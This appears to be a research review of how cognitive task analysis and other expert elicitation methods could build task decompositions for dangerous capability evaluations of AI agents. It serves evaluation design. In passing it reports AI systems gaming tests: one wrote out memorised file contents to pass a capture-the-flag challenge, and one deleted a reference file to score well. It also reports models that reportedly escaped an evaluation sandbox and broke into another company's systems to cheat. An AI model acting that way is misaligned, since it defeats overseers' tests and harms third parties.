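# Cognitive task analysis and the design of dangerous capability evaluations for AI agents

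## Dangerous capability evaluations and their need for task decompositions

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could carry out, or help someone else carry out, an activity that causes severe harm, such as a destructive cyberattack or the release of a pathogen. AI developers run these tests before they release a model and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that safeguards against misuse are costly and can get in the way of beneficial uses, so a developer has to find out when a model has become capable enough to need them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that companies increasingly rely on external evaluations before deployment, though the evaluators often get limited access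 to the model and little time.

Few dangerous capability evaluations test a harmful activity as a whole. Most rely on a task decomposition, in which designers divide the activity into smaller parts that they can test and score. They usually base these parts on experts' accounts of how people do the work. Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of interview and observation methods for learning what experts notice, know and decide while they work. It comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines and procedures, and analysts apply it mainly to the decision points and mentally demanding parts of a job. CTA seems a natural source of task decompositions, but an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through tools over many steps towards a goal, may not do the work the way a person does.

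Developers usually state in advance what level of capability would call for more safeguards, then use evaluations to test whether a model has reached that threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of the Forum's members, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most describe some version of either a model that lets people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks or a model that carries out an attack from start to finish with no human help. The first kind of threshold concerns uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI system than with other resources alone. Developers refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Forum concedes that these words leave much to each developer's judgement.

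*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible pathway to harm. Evaluators therefore have to specify the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model removes, and the physical or human obstacles that remain. To do this, they need a description of the pathway, which is the task decomposition.

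### Four forms of test, all of them proxies

Question sets are the easiest form of evaluation to run on many models. A model answers multiple-choice or open questions about a subject such as laboratory troubleshooting, and software or an expert marks the answers. The evaluator assumes that the questions a model can answer indicate what it could teach someone to do. That assumption is loose because a model can reach the right option by guessing, by eliminating the wrong ones or by understanding the subject, and it gets the same mark in each case, as Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) at Pattern Labs, a company that builds safety evaluations, point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*

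In agent tasks, the model must accomplish a goal using tools and a working computer environment. The common cyber version is the capture-the-flag challenge, a self-contained security puzzle that the agent solves by finding a hidden string. These challenges require real skills, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that the agent knows exactly what it is looking for, whereas an attacker works in much more ambiguous conditions. Published solutions also leak into training data. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that wrote out a command together with the correct contents of a file it had never opened, then submitted the hidden string and passed. Cutting off internet access makes the test less realistic, since real attackers have it. But an agent with access may look up a known weakness, and the test then doesn't measure its ability to find new ones.

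A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which an agent must work through many steps, learning from what it finds. A range is closer to a whole operation than a single puzzle is, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that ranges may not capture real conditions because nobody is defending the network.

In human uplift trials, researchers give one group of people an AI system and another group ordinary resources such as a search engine, set both the same task and compare the results. These trials are the form of evaluation most directly relevant to the non-expert threshold, but also the hardest to do well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists recruitment, realism and statistical power as known difficulties. It cites an early trial in which small groups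 worked on biological-weapons tasks with or without GPT-4, and the researchers found no statistically significant effect. With small groups, such a result is compatible with either no uplift or a moderate amount.

All four forms rest on proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful activity because designers believe that performance on them tracks the ability to cause the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* attributes their use to ethics and cost. Evaluators cannot watch an amateur try to build a biological weapon with AI help, but they can check whether a model helps the amateur pass a test on the process. CSIS also observes that safe tests cannot reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or military systems. More realistic evaluations are sometimes possible, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes them as often slow and costly, particularly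 when they need many qualified participants, and finds that mapping results to real-world harm remains difficult.

### From a threat to a list of tasks

Published methods for designing these evaluations begin with threat modelling, in which analysts work out who might misuse a model, for what purpose and by what path. For cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write the path down as a "kill chain", or more neutrally an attack chain, which is the sequence of phases an attacker must complete, from reconnaissance to the final objective. Companies usually base these chains on existing frameworks. They take the order of events from the Cyber Kill Chain, published by the defence company Lockheed Martin, and the possible actions within each phase from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Analysts then look for bottlenecks, the parts that take most of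 the effort or stop most people who try them, and choose tests that show whether a model makes those parts easier.

Gekker and colleagues start one stage earlier, with the decision that the test is meant to inform. In their worked example, an official must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official considers only the coming year, one jurisdiction and insiders, meaning developers employed at the facilities. These choices determine which capabilities count as critical. Gekker and colleagues look for capabilities that remove a bottleneck, handle the hardest part of the work or let an attacker operate at much larger scale. The example excludes general programming skill, because the insiders already have it, and reconnaissance from outside, because they know the place. The remaining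 critical capability is moving from one system to another inside the network and doing damage there, and the example sets the danger threshold at success in 10% of attempts.

The example also shows how much a decomposition depends on the actor. If the actor were a stranger instead of an insider, reconnaissance would return to the list. An evaluator testing an autonomous agent cannot assume that it knows anything an employee would have learned from working there.

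Biological evaluations follow the same pattern. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires a threat model for each capability category the company tracks, and OpenAI describes biology tests "developed by domain experts" that span five stages, from ideation to release. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) states that a benchmark for biology agents is particularly informative when its tasks correspond to individual steps on a pathway to harm, so that the scores together give an estimate for the whole pathway. It adds that its own three tasks leave some steps untested.

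That gap is common, and someone still has to judge the evidence as a whole. The Frontier Model Forum recommends deciding on cumulative evidence from several evaluations, but says it is still unclear which combination would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, have to be more definite. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes the inability argument, on which developers then mainly relied. It holds that the model cannot do the harmful thing even if nobody tries to stop it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind such arguments: a model that does not show a capability under test probably cannot cause harm with it, and evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous capability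 before the capability appears.

Balesni and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as a procedure with four steps:

1. Evaluators draw a graph of the relevant capabilities, with arrows to show which depend on which.
2. They choose tasks that measure those capabilities.
3. They run the tasks and turn each result into a probability that the model can do the task.
4. They combine these into a probability for the capability at the top of the graph.

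Balesni and colleagues say that in practice evaluators usually don't draw the graph or assign explicit probabilities. Setting out the steps shows what the conclusion depends on. The graph must contain every capability that could lead to harm in the given setting. The tasks must cover the whole graph, unless failure on the tested parts reliably predicts failure on the rest. They must also be realistic enough for the results to carry over to deployment. Finally, the testers must have elicited something close to the model's best performance. Only the last assumption can be met without knowing the activity well. Balesni and colleagues recommend consulting a diverse set of experts and updating the graph regularly, but they report that no agreed procedure exists for ensuring it is complete.

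### Content validity and predictive validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested an AI model, and AI researchers now use their terms. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines content validity as whether a test represents all important aspects of what it measures. A decomposition has content validity if the tested parts cover what the real activity requires. Predictive validity is whether a test predicts later outcomes, in this case whether scores on the parts predict success at the whole activity.

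To assess the list's content validity, analysts could compare it with records of real cases, such as incident reports, and check that it includes every step that mattered. They could also have separate groups of experts draw up lists independently, then count the items that only one group included. For AI agents, they could also check the list against logs of successful runs. If an agent reaches the goal through a step that nobody listed, or without a step that the list treats as necessary, the list is wrong for that agent, even if it accurately describes how a person would do the task.

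Predictive validity requires a different kind of study, in which the same people or systems attempt both the parts and the whole task, and it holds only if scores on the parts forecast who completes the whole. When the whole task would be a crime or a catastrophe, researchers must substitute a harmless task with a similar structure, and the inference from the harmless task to the harmful one remains unproven. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the wider the gap between what a test measures and what someone claims from it, the stronger the evidence has to be. For example, if a system solves Olympiad mathematics problems, the claim that it can reason like a human expert needs much more additional evidence than the claim that it can do textbook linear algebra. The gap is also wide between passing a quiz on laboratory methods and completing a weapon.

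Current practice gives little reason to assume either kind. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review covered benchmarks in general, so the rates for dangerous capability evaluations may differ.

Structural and predictive evidence about a decomposition can differ, so one cannot replace the other. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 421 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of them meant to capture economic usefulness. A structural test, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together, found no separate factor for the economic benchmarks. Yet summarising the scores with three factors predicted results on the other eight benchmarks better than a single index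 did, at least with linear methods. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance and closely tracked models' release dates. Validating a decomposition by correlation is therefore risky, because newer models tend to do better at nearly everything, and scores on a badly chosen list of parts could still correlate with success at the whole task.

### The arithmetic of a chain

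Suppose an activity takes ten steps, and an agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time, given that it has completed the steps before. Its chance of completing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If there is a second, independent route to the same end with the same chance of success, the agent fails only if both routes fail. That happens about 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65), so the agent's chance of success rises to about 58%. An evaluator whose decomposition omits the second route would report 35% and understate the risk.

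| Assumption | Chance of reaching the end |
|---|---|
| One route, ten steps at 85% each | 20% |
| One route, ten steps at 90% each | 35% |
| One route, ten steps at 95% each | 60% |
| One route, nine steps at 90% and one at 50% | 19% |
| One route, ten steps at 90%, with one independent retry at each | 90% |
| Two independent routes, each of ten steps at 90% | 58% |

Small errors compound, so a mistake of five percentage points in every step moves the result from 35% to 20% or 60%. A single hard step nearly halves the overall probability, which is why evaluators look for bottlenecks. Retries matter even more, and a software agent can often make them, though not where a failed attempt alerts a defender or uses up scarce material. An evaluator who lists only eight of the ten steps would arrive at 43% and overstate the risk, whereas leaving out a route would understate it.

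Real steps and routes are rarely independent. Multiplying the probabilities along one route is valid so long as each is conditional on the steps before it, but a designer who starts every task from a clean, prepared state doesn't measure those conditional probabilities. In a real attempt, careless early work may spoil a later step, and an agent that can pass the early steps is probably better than average at the later ones. Routes can also depend on each other. If one missing skill blocks both, the second route adds nothing and the total stays at 35%. If the second works only when the first fails, the total reaches 70%. The 58% figure lies between these two values.

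The layout of the routes matters more to an inability argument than any of these percentages. Failing a step shows that an agent cannot reach the end only if every route includes that step, and agents do take routes that nobody wrote down. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging test that scored a system on matching its output to the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, produced nothing and received a nearly perfect score. A far more serious case followed in July 2026. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

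For a single test, Gekker and colleagues propose mapping all the outputs that would pass it, so that no easier approach goes unnoticed. For a suite, they recommend overlapping tests to check hidden assumptions about how a model will tackle a problem. Both measures help, but a designer can map only the approaches that someone has thought of. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that either a person or the AI system may set the intermediate steps of a test. When a person sets them, the score measures how well the agent follows a human workflow, and the agent may do better or worse when it chooses its own steps.

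### The experts behind the lists

The steps, the routes and often the probabilities come from experts, so how designers question them matters. The Frontier Model Forum mentions consultations with domain experts, surveys, workshops and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated incident. These are all forms of expert elicitation, which is any structured way of getting knowledge or estimates from experts. CTA is another form, but the Forum does not mention it.

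Cognitive task analysis (CTA) appears to be missing from public dangerous capability evaluations. Two arXiv searches and one web search on 6 December 2026 returned 29 results. Judging by titles and excerpts, none was a dangerous capability evaluation that named CTA as its method, and earlier searches had found none either. These searches were too small to rule out such an evaluation, and they could not find unpublished ones. Some designers may also interview experts in much the same way without using the name. For now, the evidence on whether CTA could supply valid task decompositions is indirect and has to come from CTA's record in other fields, evaluations whose designers consulted experts by other means, and comparisons between how people and agents work.

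The nearest result was *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), which used CTA interviews to help decide how people and AI systems should share a task. The interviews gave good insight into the work's complexity, its uncertainties and its reliance on unwritten knowledge. The study notes a potential limitation, that CTA deliberately concentrates on decision points and mentally demanding work. This focus is useful to an evaluation designer when the steps people find hard are also the ones where an agent gets stuck. If an agent gets stuck on a step that any expert does without thinking, the interviews could easily miss it.

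## How cognitive task analysis works and how much of expert work it captures

CTA concentrates on difficult decisions because older descriptions of work tended to leave them out. Industrial analysts recorded workers' visible actions, which suited repetitive physical jobs. As machines took over those jobs, people were left with work that required diagnosis and judgement. According to Laura Militello's *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (2026), the term came into use in the 1970s among researchers who wanted to help novices think more like experts. Research communities then developed methods largely independently, and a 2011 survey classified more than a hundred of them.

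The best-known interviews come from naturalistic decision making, a research movement that began with a meeting in 1989. Its members doubted that laboratory tasks set for university students could explain how experienced people decide under pressure. The laboratory research had led to formal procedures in which a person lists criteria, generates several options and scores each one. A fire commander rarely has time for that, and Militello finds limited evidence that people decide this way even when they have time. Researchers in the movement cared more about the cues and judgements behind skilled performance than about a full list of steps. Other users of CTA, including the educational psychologist Richard Clark, try to write out whole procedures, usually to train people. Most of the evidence on how much experts leave out comes from this second group.

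### Goals, sub-goals and plans

Hierarchical task analysis is the main alternative, and at first sight it looks closer to what an evaluation designer needs. *The development and testing of a semi-automated Hierarchical Task Analysis process* traces it to the 1960s, when its developers wanted to understand the skills in complex, non-repetitive operating jobs. The analyst starts with a goal, divides it into sub-goals, and writes a plan that states when to pursue each one. In a fire service, for example, the goal of evacuating a building might divide into finding out who is missing, searching, and bringing people to safety.

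Annett's *Hierarchical Task Analysis* defines the basic unit, an operation, by its goal, the input that triggers it, the action that achieves the goal, and the feedback that ends it. For a search, the input might be a report that someone is missing, and the feedback might be that the crew has checked every room. The analyst keeps dividing operations into smaller ones until the source of a performance failure is clear enough to suggest a remedy. An evaluator who divides up a cyberattack must also decide when to stop, and the usual lists of attack phases don't include a rule for this.

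Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, calls the method a core approach in ergonomics that has been in continuous use for more than thirty years. It can include mental work, and Annett says explicitly that the failure an analyst traces may be cognitive. But labelling a step "decide where to search" does not explain how a commander decides. CTA starts from such a step, and its methods differ mainly in how they get the expert to reveal the thinking behind it.

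### The critical decision method

In the critical decision method, an interviewer takes an expert back through one difficult event from the expert's career. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it in 1988 with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco, in a project with fireground commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to his *Critical Decision Method*. In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, Klein and MacGregor (1988) present it as an extension of the critical incident technique, an older method for collecting detailed accounts of particular events. The critical decision method uses the event to find out what people noticed and thought, whereas the older technique records what they did.

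An interview can last two hours. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, describe four passes through the same story, known as sweeps:

1. **Recall.** The expert chooses an incident in which they made the decisions themselves and their actions affected the outcome. They tell it from start to finish, without interruption, and the interviewer then checks whether anything important happened before or after.
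2. **Timeline.** The interviewer tells the story back and invites corrections. Together they put the turning points in order, sometimes on movable notes. In one study of emergency commanders, it helped to ask which scenes a Hollywood film of the incident would need.
3. **Probing.** At each turning point the interviewer asks which cues were present or absent, what they meant, what the expert expected to happen, which goals and options they considered, and what they were unsure of.
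4. **What if.** The interviewer changes the facts. Would a novice have acted differently? What would the expert do now, with hindsight?

Each interview produces a narrative, a timeline and notes on each decision. Analysts then look for patterns across interviews. In the study of emergency commanders, researchers collected more than 51 hours of interviews with 31 people. They used these to identify the main challenges of command and develop a theory of why commanders sometimes fail to decide. These findings are useful, but an evaluator could not turn them directly into a list of tasks.

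The method also requires access to someone who has lived through the event. Interviewers can find such people in hospitals and fire services. For an activity such as building a biological weapon, they would usually have to settle for people who have done lawful work that resembles part of it.

### Applied cognitive task analysis and thinking aloud

The critical decision method takes practice to do well, and new interviewers find it particularly hard to elicit a suitable incident. The US Navy wanted a method its course designers could learn quickly. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) describes the result, which consists of three shorter interviews and a table for combining their findings.

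The first interview produces a task diagram. The expert breaks the job into three to six steps and marks those that need difficult thinking, which generally takes 20 minutes or less. The diagram is limited to six steps because it serves only to show which steps the later interviews should examine. An evaluator who used it as a task decomposition would have a list of steps without the details of how the expert performs them.

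The next step is the knowledge audit, which is designed to take about an hour and produces an inventory of examples of expert skill. The interviewer asks about skills that research has found to separate experts from novices, such as spotting an anomaly, working out how a situation arose, improvising when the standard procedure fails, and knowing when equipment is misleading. For each skill, the expert gives a real example, describes the cues and strategies involved, and explains why an inexperienced person would struggle.

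In the simulation interview, the expert works through a challenging scenario, lists the main events and decisions in it, and explains each one. The scenario can be a page of text, since Militello and colleagues found that realism mattered little as long as the case was hard. If several experts work through the same scenario, the interviewer can see where they read the situation differently or would accept different actions. This part of CTA is the most likely to turn up the alternative routes that an evaluator needs. However, the developers simplified the interview by removing the question that asked directly for alternatives, because student interviewers had trouble separating its answers from answers about novices' mistakes.

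In a think-aloud protocol, the expert performs a real or simulated task and says what they are thinking while a researcher records it. Analysts divide the transcript into short segments and code each as, for instance, an observation, a prediction or a choice. In *Protocol Analysis of Expert/Novice Command Decision Making during Simulated Fire Ground Incidents*, professional urban firefighters thought aloud while playing the commander at simulated fires. Because the method doesn't rely on memory, the transcript preserves the order in which thoughts occurred, which people often tidy up when they recall an event later. It doesn't capture what the expert does without conscious thought.

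### From an interview to a finished table

Militello and colleagues worked with fire commanders in Ohio and published an example of how an interview becomes a table. In the knowledge audit, an interviewer asked how experts use their understanding of how a situation arose. The commander described an explosion in a row of offices. Crews should search the office areas first, because people are likely to be there, and consult the safety data sheets that list any dangerous chemicals on the site. A novice would start at the source of the explosion and work outwards, as training for other incidents teaches.

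Another question was about noticing. The commander said that searchers can sometimes hear victims breathing, but the noise of the fire and of their own breathing apparatus makes them hard to hear, so both partners stop, hold their breath and listen.

The simulation interview added details about a fire on a freezing night. The commander would account for people by name and check neighbours' reports in person. A crew that loses count may search for people who aren't there. The commander also listed signs of collapse, such as cracking walls, groaning floors and popping girders, and warned that ventilating the attic could draw the fire upwards.

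The analyst then selects what matters for the project and sorts it under four headings. The example table has these two rows, here slightly condensed:

| Difficult judgement | Why it is difficult | Common error | Cues and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to search after an explosion | Novices may have no training in explosions, and not everyone knows about the safety data sheets | Starting at the source, which is right for most other incidents | Start where victims are most likely to be; check the sheets for chemicals; consider the type of building and the risk of another explosion |
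| Finding victims in a burning building | There are many distracting noises, and a tired or nervous searcher breathes loudly | Mistaking one's own breathing for a victim's | Both partners hold their breath and listen for crying, talking or things being knocked over |

A course designer can use this table immediately, but an evaluation designer gets only two well-described difficulties, each of which could become a test item, and no account of the work around them. The table omits tasks like connecting a hose or opening a locked door because commanders don't find them mentally demanding, though they might be hard for a robot.

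### What experts leave out

Advocates of CTA often say that experts omit about 70% of what they know when they describe their work. The figure comes from respectable research, but the samples were very small.

In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a tube that keeps blood flowing past an injury in the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, and five did so with visual aids and surgical instruments in front of them. One, chosen at random, had a CTA interview, and an eleventh surgeon approved the resulting protocol. The surgeons who described the procedure unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps.

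The study also found that CTA produced an account about 70% more complete and accurate than unaided recall, a result that is easy to confuse with the first. If unaided surgeons covered half the steps, an account 70% more complete would cover 85%. A more serious weakness of the comparison is that only one surgeon received the CTA interview, so part of the difference could be due to that surgeon being unusually articulate.

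A second study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), had a better design for this purpose. Researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation that opens the airway through the neck, then gave the same experts a CTA interview. They judged completeness against a list of 46 steps from CTA interviews with three other surgeons. While teaching, the experts omitted an average of 71% of the knowledge steps, 51% of the action steps and 73% of the decision steps. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

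The 73% figure for decisions is based on only fifteen observations, since the list had five decision steps and there were three teachers. They left out eleven, and one more or one fewer omission would have changed the figure by almost seven percentage points. The finding that experts leave out a great deal is still credible, because it held for every kind of step and fits what psychologists know about practised skills, which people come to perform without being aware of each part. But the 70% figure may not hold for computer security or laboratory work.

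In the same study, the surgeons described 44% of the steps before any prompting in the CTA interview and 66% with prompts. CTA therefore recovered 11 steps that ordinary questioning had missed, but a single expert's account still omitted 15 of the 46 steps on average. This result is quoted less often, but it matters more to the designer of an evaluation.

An evaluator who does not know all the steps in a procedure can overestimate the chance of completing it. If each of the 46 steps has a 99% chance of success, given success on those before, someone would complete the whole procedure about 63% of the time. An evaluator who knew only 31 of the steps would calculate 73%. The error grows quickly if the omitted steps are harder than the rest, and decisions are among the steps that experts omit most.

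Even the 66% is uncertain, because the full list of steps also came from CTA. If all three surgeons who supplied the list overlooked a step, it could not be counted as missing, and the interviews would look more complete than they were. The list may also include one surgeon's habits that another can safely skip. Some "omissions" may therefore be only differences in technique, and we cannot tell from the study which ones.

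Interviewing more experts helps, but it is hard to say by how much. If three experts each described 66% of the steps and their omissions were unrelated, all three would miss only about 4% of the steps (0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34). The real share is probably higher, because every experienced surgeon has practised the same basic movements until they need no thought, and all three are likely to leave out the same ones. Militello and colleagues generally recommend three to five experts for each project, based on their experience, but they don't report measuring what the fourth or fifth expert adds.

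### Agreement between analysts

A decomposition should not depend heavily on who conducted the interviews. Militello and colleagues tested their three short interview methods with 23 graduate students who did not know the fields they would study. Twelve students investigated how fire commanders assess a scene, and eleven investigated how Navy electronic warfare technicians analyse signals for threats. All attended a two-hour introduction to CTA. About half then had six hours of training in the three methods, while the others planned their questions however they liked. Each student led one interview, observed another, and wrote up tables and training material.

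The trained students did well by most measures. Two researchers judged 93% of the items in their tables to be about thinking rather than facts or visible behaviour. Experts estimated that at least 90% of the tables' content would be known only to experienced people. But Militello and colleagues were surprised to find few differences between the trained and untrained groups. The groups were small, with a lot of variation within each. The untrained interviewers had also learned to fill in the final table, and some may have used its headings as a guide. Knowing what to look for may matter more than following a particular interview method.

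It is harder to judge whether different students found the same things. The researchers tried to count the items that the students' tables had in common, but gave up because they could not reliably decide whether entries such as "look of the smoke" and "color and movement of smoke" were the same item. From a looser reading, they concluded that most students had not produced identical lists. The students had still covered similar broad categories, such as assessing the situation and planning.

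The study reports agreement rates only for how people classified or rated the material after the interviews. Two coders agreed 81% of the time when they sorted the firefighting items into three parts of the commander's job. Since 62% of the trained students' items fell into one of the three, coders who assigned labels at random in similar proportions would have agreed nearly half the time. Two Navy electronic warfare instructors who rated whether proposed changes to a training manual were important agreed on only 34% of them. They had served on different types of ship, where the job differs, and taught different courses. An evaluator who asks two security specialists which steps of an attack matter could find similar disagreement if their experience differs in the same way.

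Accuracy was also lower in the more technical field. Experts rated 92% of the firefighting learning objectives accurate but only 54% of those for electronic warfare. The students had struggled with the terminology, though in some cases the rater could tell what they had meant. In cyber operations or biology, an interviewer with no technical background could easily write a plausible task that no specialist would recognise. Brown and colleagues advise interviewers to become "quasi-experts" before they begin.

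After two interviews, the trained students had incomplete lists but little sense that anything was missing. They tended to disagree that they wanted more interviews to get more information.

Earlier studies offer some evidence that interviewees' accounts are reliable. Militello cites research in which interviewees described an incident the same way three and five months after the first interview. In other work, independent nurses judged the findings of critical decision interviews accurate and useful, and the interviews brought out expertise that existing training materials lacked. However, consistent accounts may still be incomplete, because an expert may leave out the same step each time.

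### What better training proves

The largest body of evidence for CTA concerns training. Brown and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Colleen Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon, which combined 20 studies of CTA in training design and found an average effect (Hedges' g) of 0.871, which few methods in education match. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that the average person trained with CTA would do better than about 81% of the comparison group.

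This is good evidence that CTA finds things human learners need and would not otherwise get. It is much weaker evidence that a CTA description is complete. A training study compares one course with another, so a CTA-based course can produce much better results and still omit a third of the steps, as long as the ordinary course omits more. Learners also fill gaps for themselves. A surgical trainee will keep a hand steady without being told to, so leaving out that instruction doesn't make the course less effective.

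An evaluator cannot count on the same help. If a decomposition leaves out a step that every person manages without instruction, nobody tests whether an AI agent can do it, and if the agent can't, the evaluator will overestimate the danger. The evaluator can also underestimate the danger. A course can improve because it teaches a strategy for coping with limited memory or attention, and an agent without that limitation may skip the strategy. If the evaluator counts the strategy as a necessary step, they will mistake skipping it for inability. Training results therefore support a description's usefulness for teaching people, but they don't establish its content validity for testing AI agents.

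### Cost, limits and AI interviewers

Militello and colleagues set out to simplify CTA because earlier techniques took a lot of labour and training and were usually impractical outside research. According to an earlier Navy manual for course designers, "interview methods require considerable effort". Preparing for the first interview in a new field can take several weeks of reading and conversation. Experts' time is also scarce. The student study was limited to two interviews per person, fewer than its designers would normally recommend.

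Shorter methods save time but lose some depth. Militello and colleagues suspected that their method gathered less information than the critical decision method, but they had no way to measure the difference. They had also dropped an interview about how team members share information, because many Navy courses didn't need it, and they listed team methods for future research. Teams often carry out skilled cyberattacks, so an account of one operator's decisions may omit the coordination that made the attack possible.

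Navy instructors feared that trying to write down expertise would produce a list of procedures that missed the real skill, which they thought people learned aboard ship. Brown and colleagues recommend CTA to management researchers, but consider it unlikely to suit research that seeks generalisable knowledge or compares two groups numerically. They suggest that the critical incident technique would probably work better for identifying the attributes of a task. Describing a task is a large part of what an evaluation designer wants, but CTA is strongest at the narrower job of explaining why a particular part is hard for people.

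The quality of an interview also depends on the interviewer's own tacit knowledge, meaning skill that a person can use but not fully put into words. *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews* used CTA to study CTA interviewing, because knowledge of how to do it well is largely tacit. The study analysed transcripts from an expert practitioner and consulted other experts.

AI could make interviews cheaper, and the closest evidence comes from software design. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) built a chatbot that interviews people about what a new program should do. In 33 simulated interviews, it made about as many errors as human interviewers and extracted a large portion of the requirements. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) gave an AI interviewer an organised map of the concerns that experienced analysts usually raise. The interviewer outperformed earlier systems by 33%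 and 21% on two measures. These interviews are easier than CTA because customers can usually say which features they want, whereas CTA is meant to uncover knowledge that experts don't realise they have.

There is little direct evidence on AI-assisted CTA. *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Johnson, 2025) reviews fifteen studies and concludes that AI works best as an assistant to a human interviewer. Johnson reports that in research on transport tasks by Van den Bent and colleagues, AI-led interviews took 10 minutes instead of 35 but missed roughly 20–30% of the concepts that human-led interviews captured, and 19–32% of the AI-generated content was material the expert had never mentioned. For an evaluator, the invented content is more worrying than the missed concepts, because a fabricated step in a decomposition looks just like a real one. The review has citation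 problems, however. The citation for its figure on expert omissions is blank, and it cites the 2013 training meta-analysis for a statement about AI that the meta-analysis does not make, so its pooled estimates are weak evidence. The transport results, if Johnson reports them correctly, also come from an earlier generation of models.

### Describing the constraints on the work

All of these methods describe work through the people who do it, whereas cognitive work analysis starts from the conditions that any way of doing the work has to respect. It grew out of Jens Rasmussen's research on industrial plant safety at the Risø laboratory in Denmark, and Kim Vicente's 1999 book *Cognitive Work Analysis* gave it its standard form. Vicente distinguished descriptions of how people should work, how they actually work, and how they could work. CTA mostly describes how people actually work, while cognitive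 work analysis aims to describe how they could work, so that designers can prepare for situations and methods that no one has yet seen.

The analysis has five phases. Analysts first describe the work domain's purposes, the principles that govern it, the functions it must perform and the physical things available. They usually arrange these in levels and link means to the ends they could serve. In the next four phases they examine, in turn, the tasks, the strategies that could accomplish them, how the work could be divided among people and machines, and the skills each worker needs. Only the last phase depends heavily on who or what the worker is.

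In the fire commander's table, "Hold your breath and listen" is good advice for a person in breathing apparatus. The underlying function is to locate people hidden by smoke, and the constraints include heat, limited time and the strength of the building. A robot could locate people with a thermal camera instead, but a collapsing floor would stop it just as it would stop a firefighter. A test that scored the robot on stopping to listen would measure how closely it imitated a person.

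The same distinction applies to software. An access rule on a computer network restricts both a human intruder and an AI agent, while fatigue, slow typing and the difficulty of reading thousands of pages of documentation restrict only the human. A decomposition built from interviews mixes the two kinds of limit because experts experience both as part of the job. The designer can use an analysis of constraints to separate them and ask which steps any agent would have to complete and which exist because people do the work.

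Analysts can still mistake an assumption for a constraint, as the designers of Gekker and colleagues' debugging test apparently did when they left the system able to delete the reference file. Cognitive work analysis encourages designers to look for such assumptions, but it is demanding to carry out and depends on experts and documents as much as CTA does. A map of what is possible also doesn't show which route an agent will choose or how often it will succeed, so evaluators have to watch agents do the work to find out.

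## Expert elicitation used to match AI systems to workplace tasks

Two studies come close to using CTA to assess AI, though both concern ordinary work rather than dangerous capabilities. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed scientists about their decisions and used the answers to judge how much of each task to hand to a machine. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) asked employees which mental abilities their work needs and compared the answers with AI systems' test results.

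### Scoring tasks from interviews with scientists

The CSIRO researchers wanted to help organisations choose between three ways of using AI. In automation, the AI system completes the task, including any decision. In augmentation, it supplies information or a recommendation and a person decides. In collaboration, the person and the system go back and forth, adapting to each other, until they reach a decision.

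The researchers drew 18 criteria from earlier work and turned each into a question with a yes/no or low/medium/high answer. Eight describe the task, such as how much it varies and whether it relies on knowledge that is hard to write down. Six concern its effects on workers, including whether they enjoy it and whether mistakes would be serious. The other four cover what the organisation needs, such as greater speed or scale. An answer scored 0 points if it favoured automation, 2 if it favoured keeping a person involved and 4 if it favoured collaboration. The researchers weighted the criteria by their own judgement, giving high stakes three times the weight of complexity.

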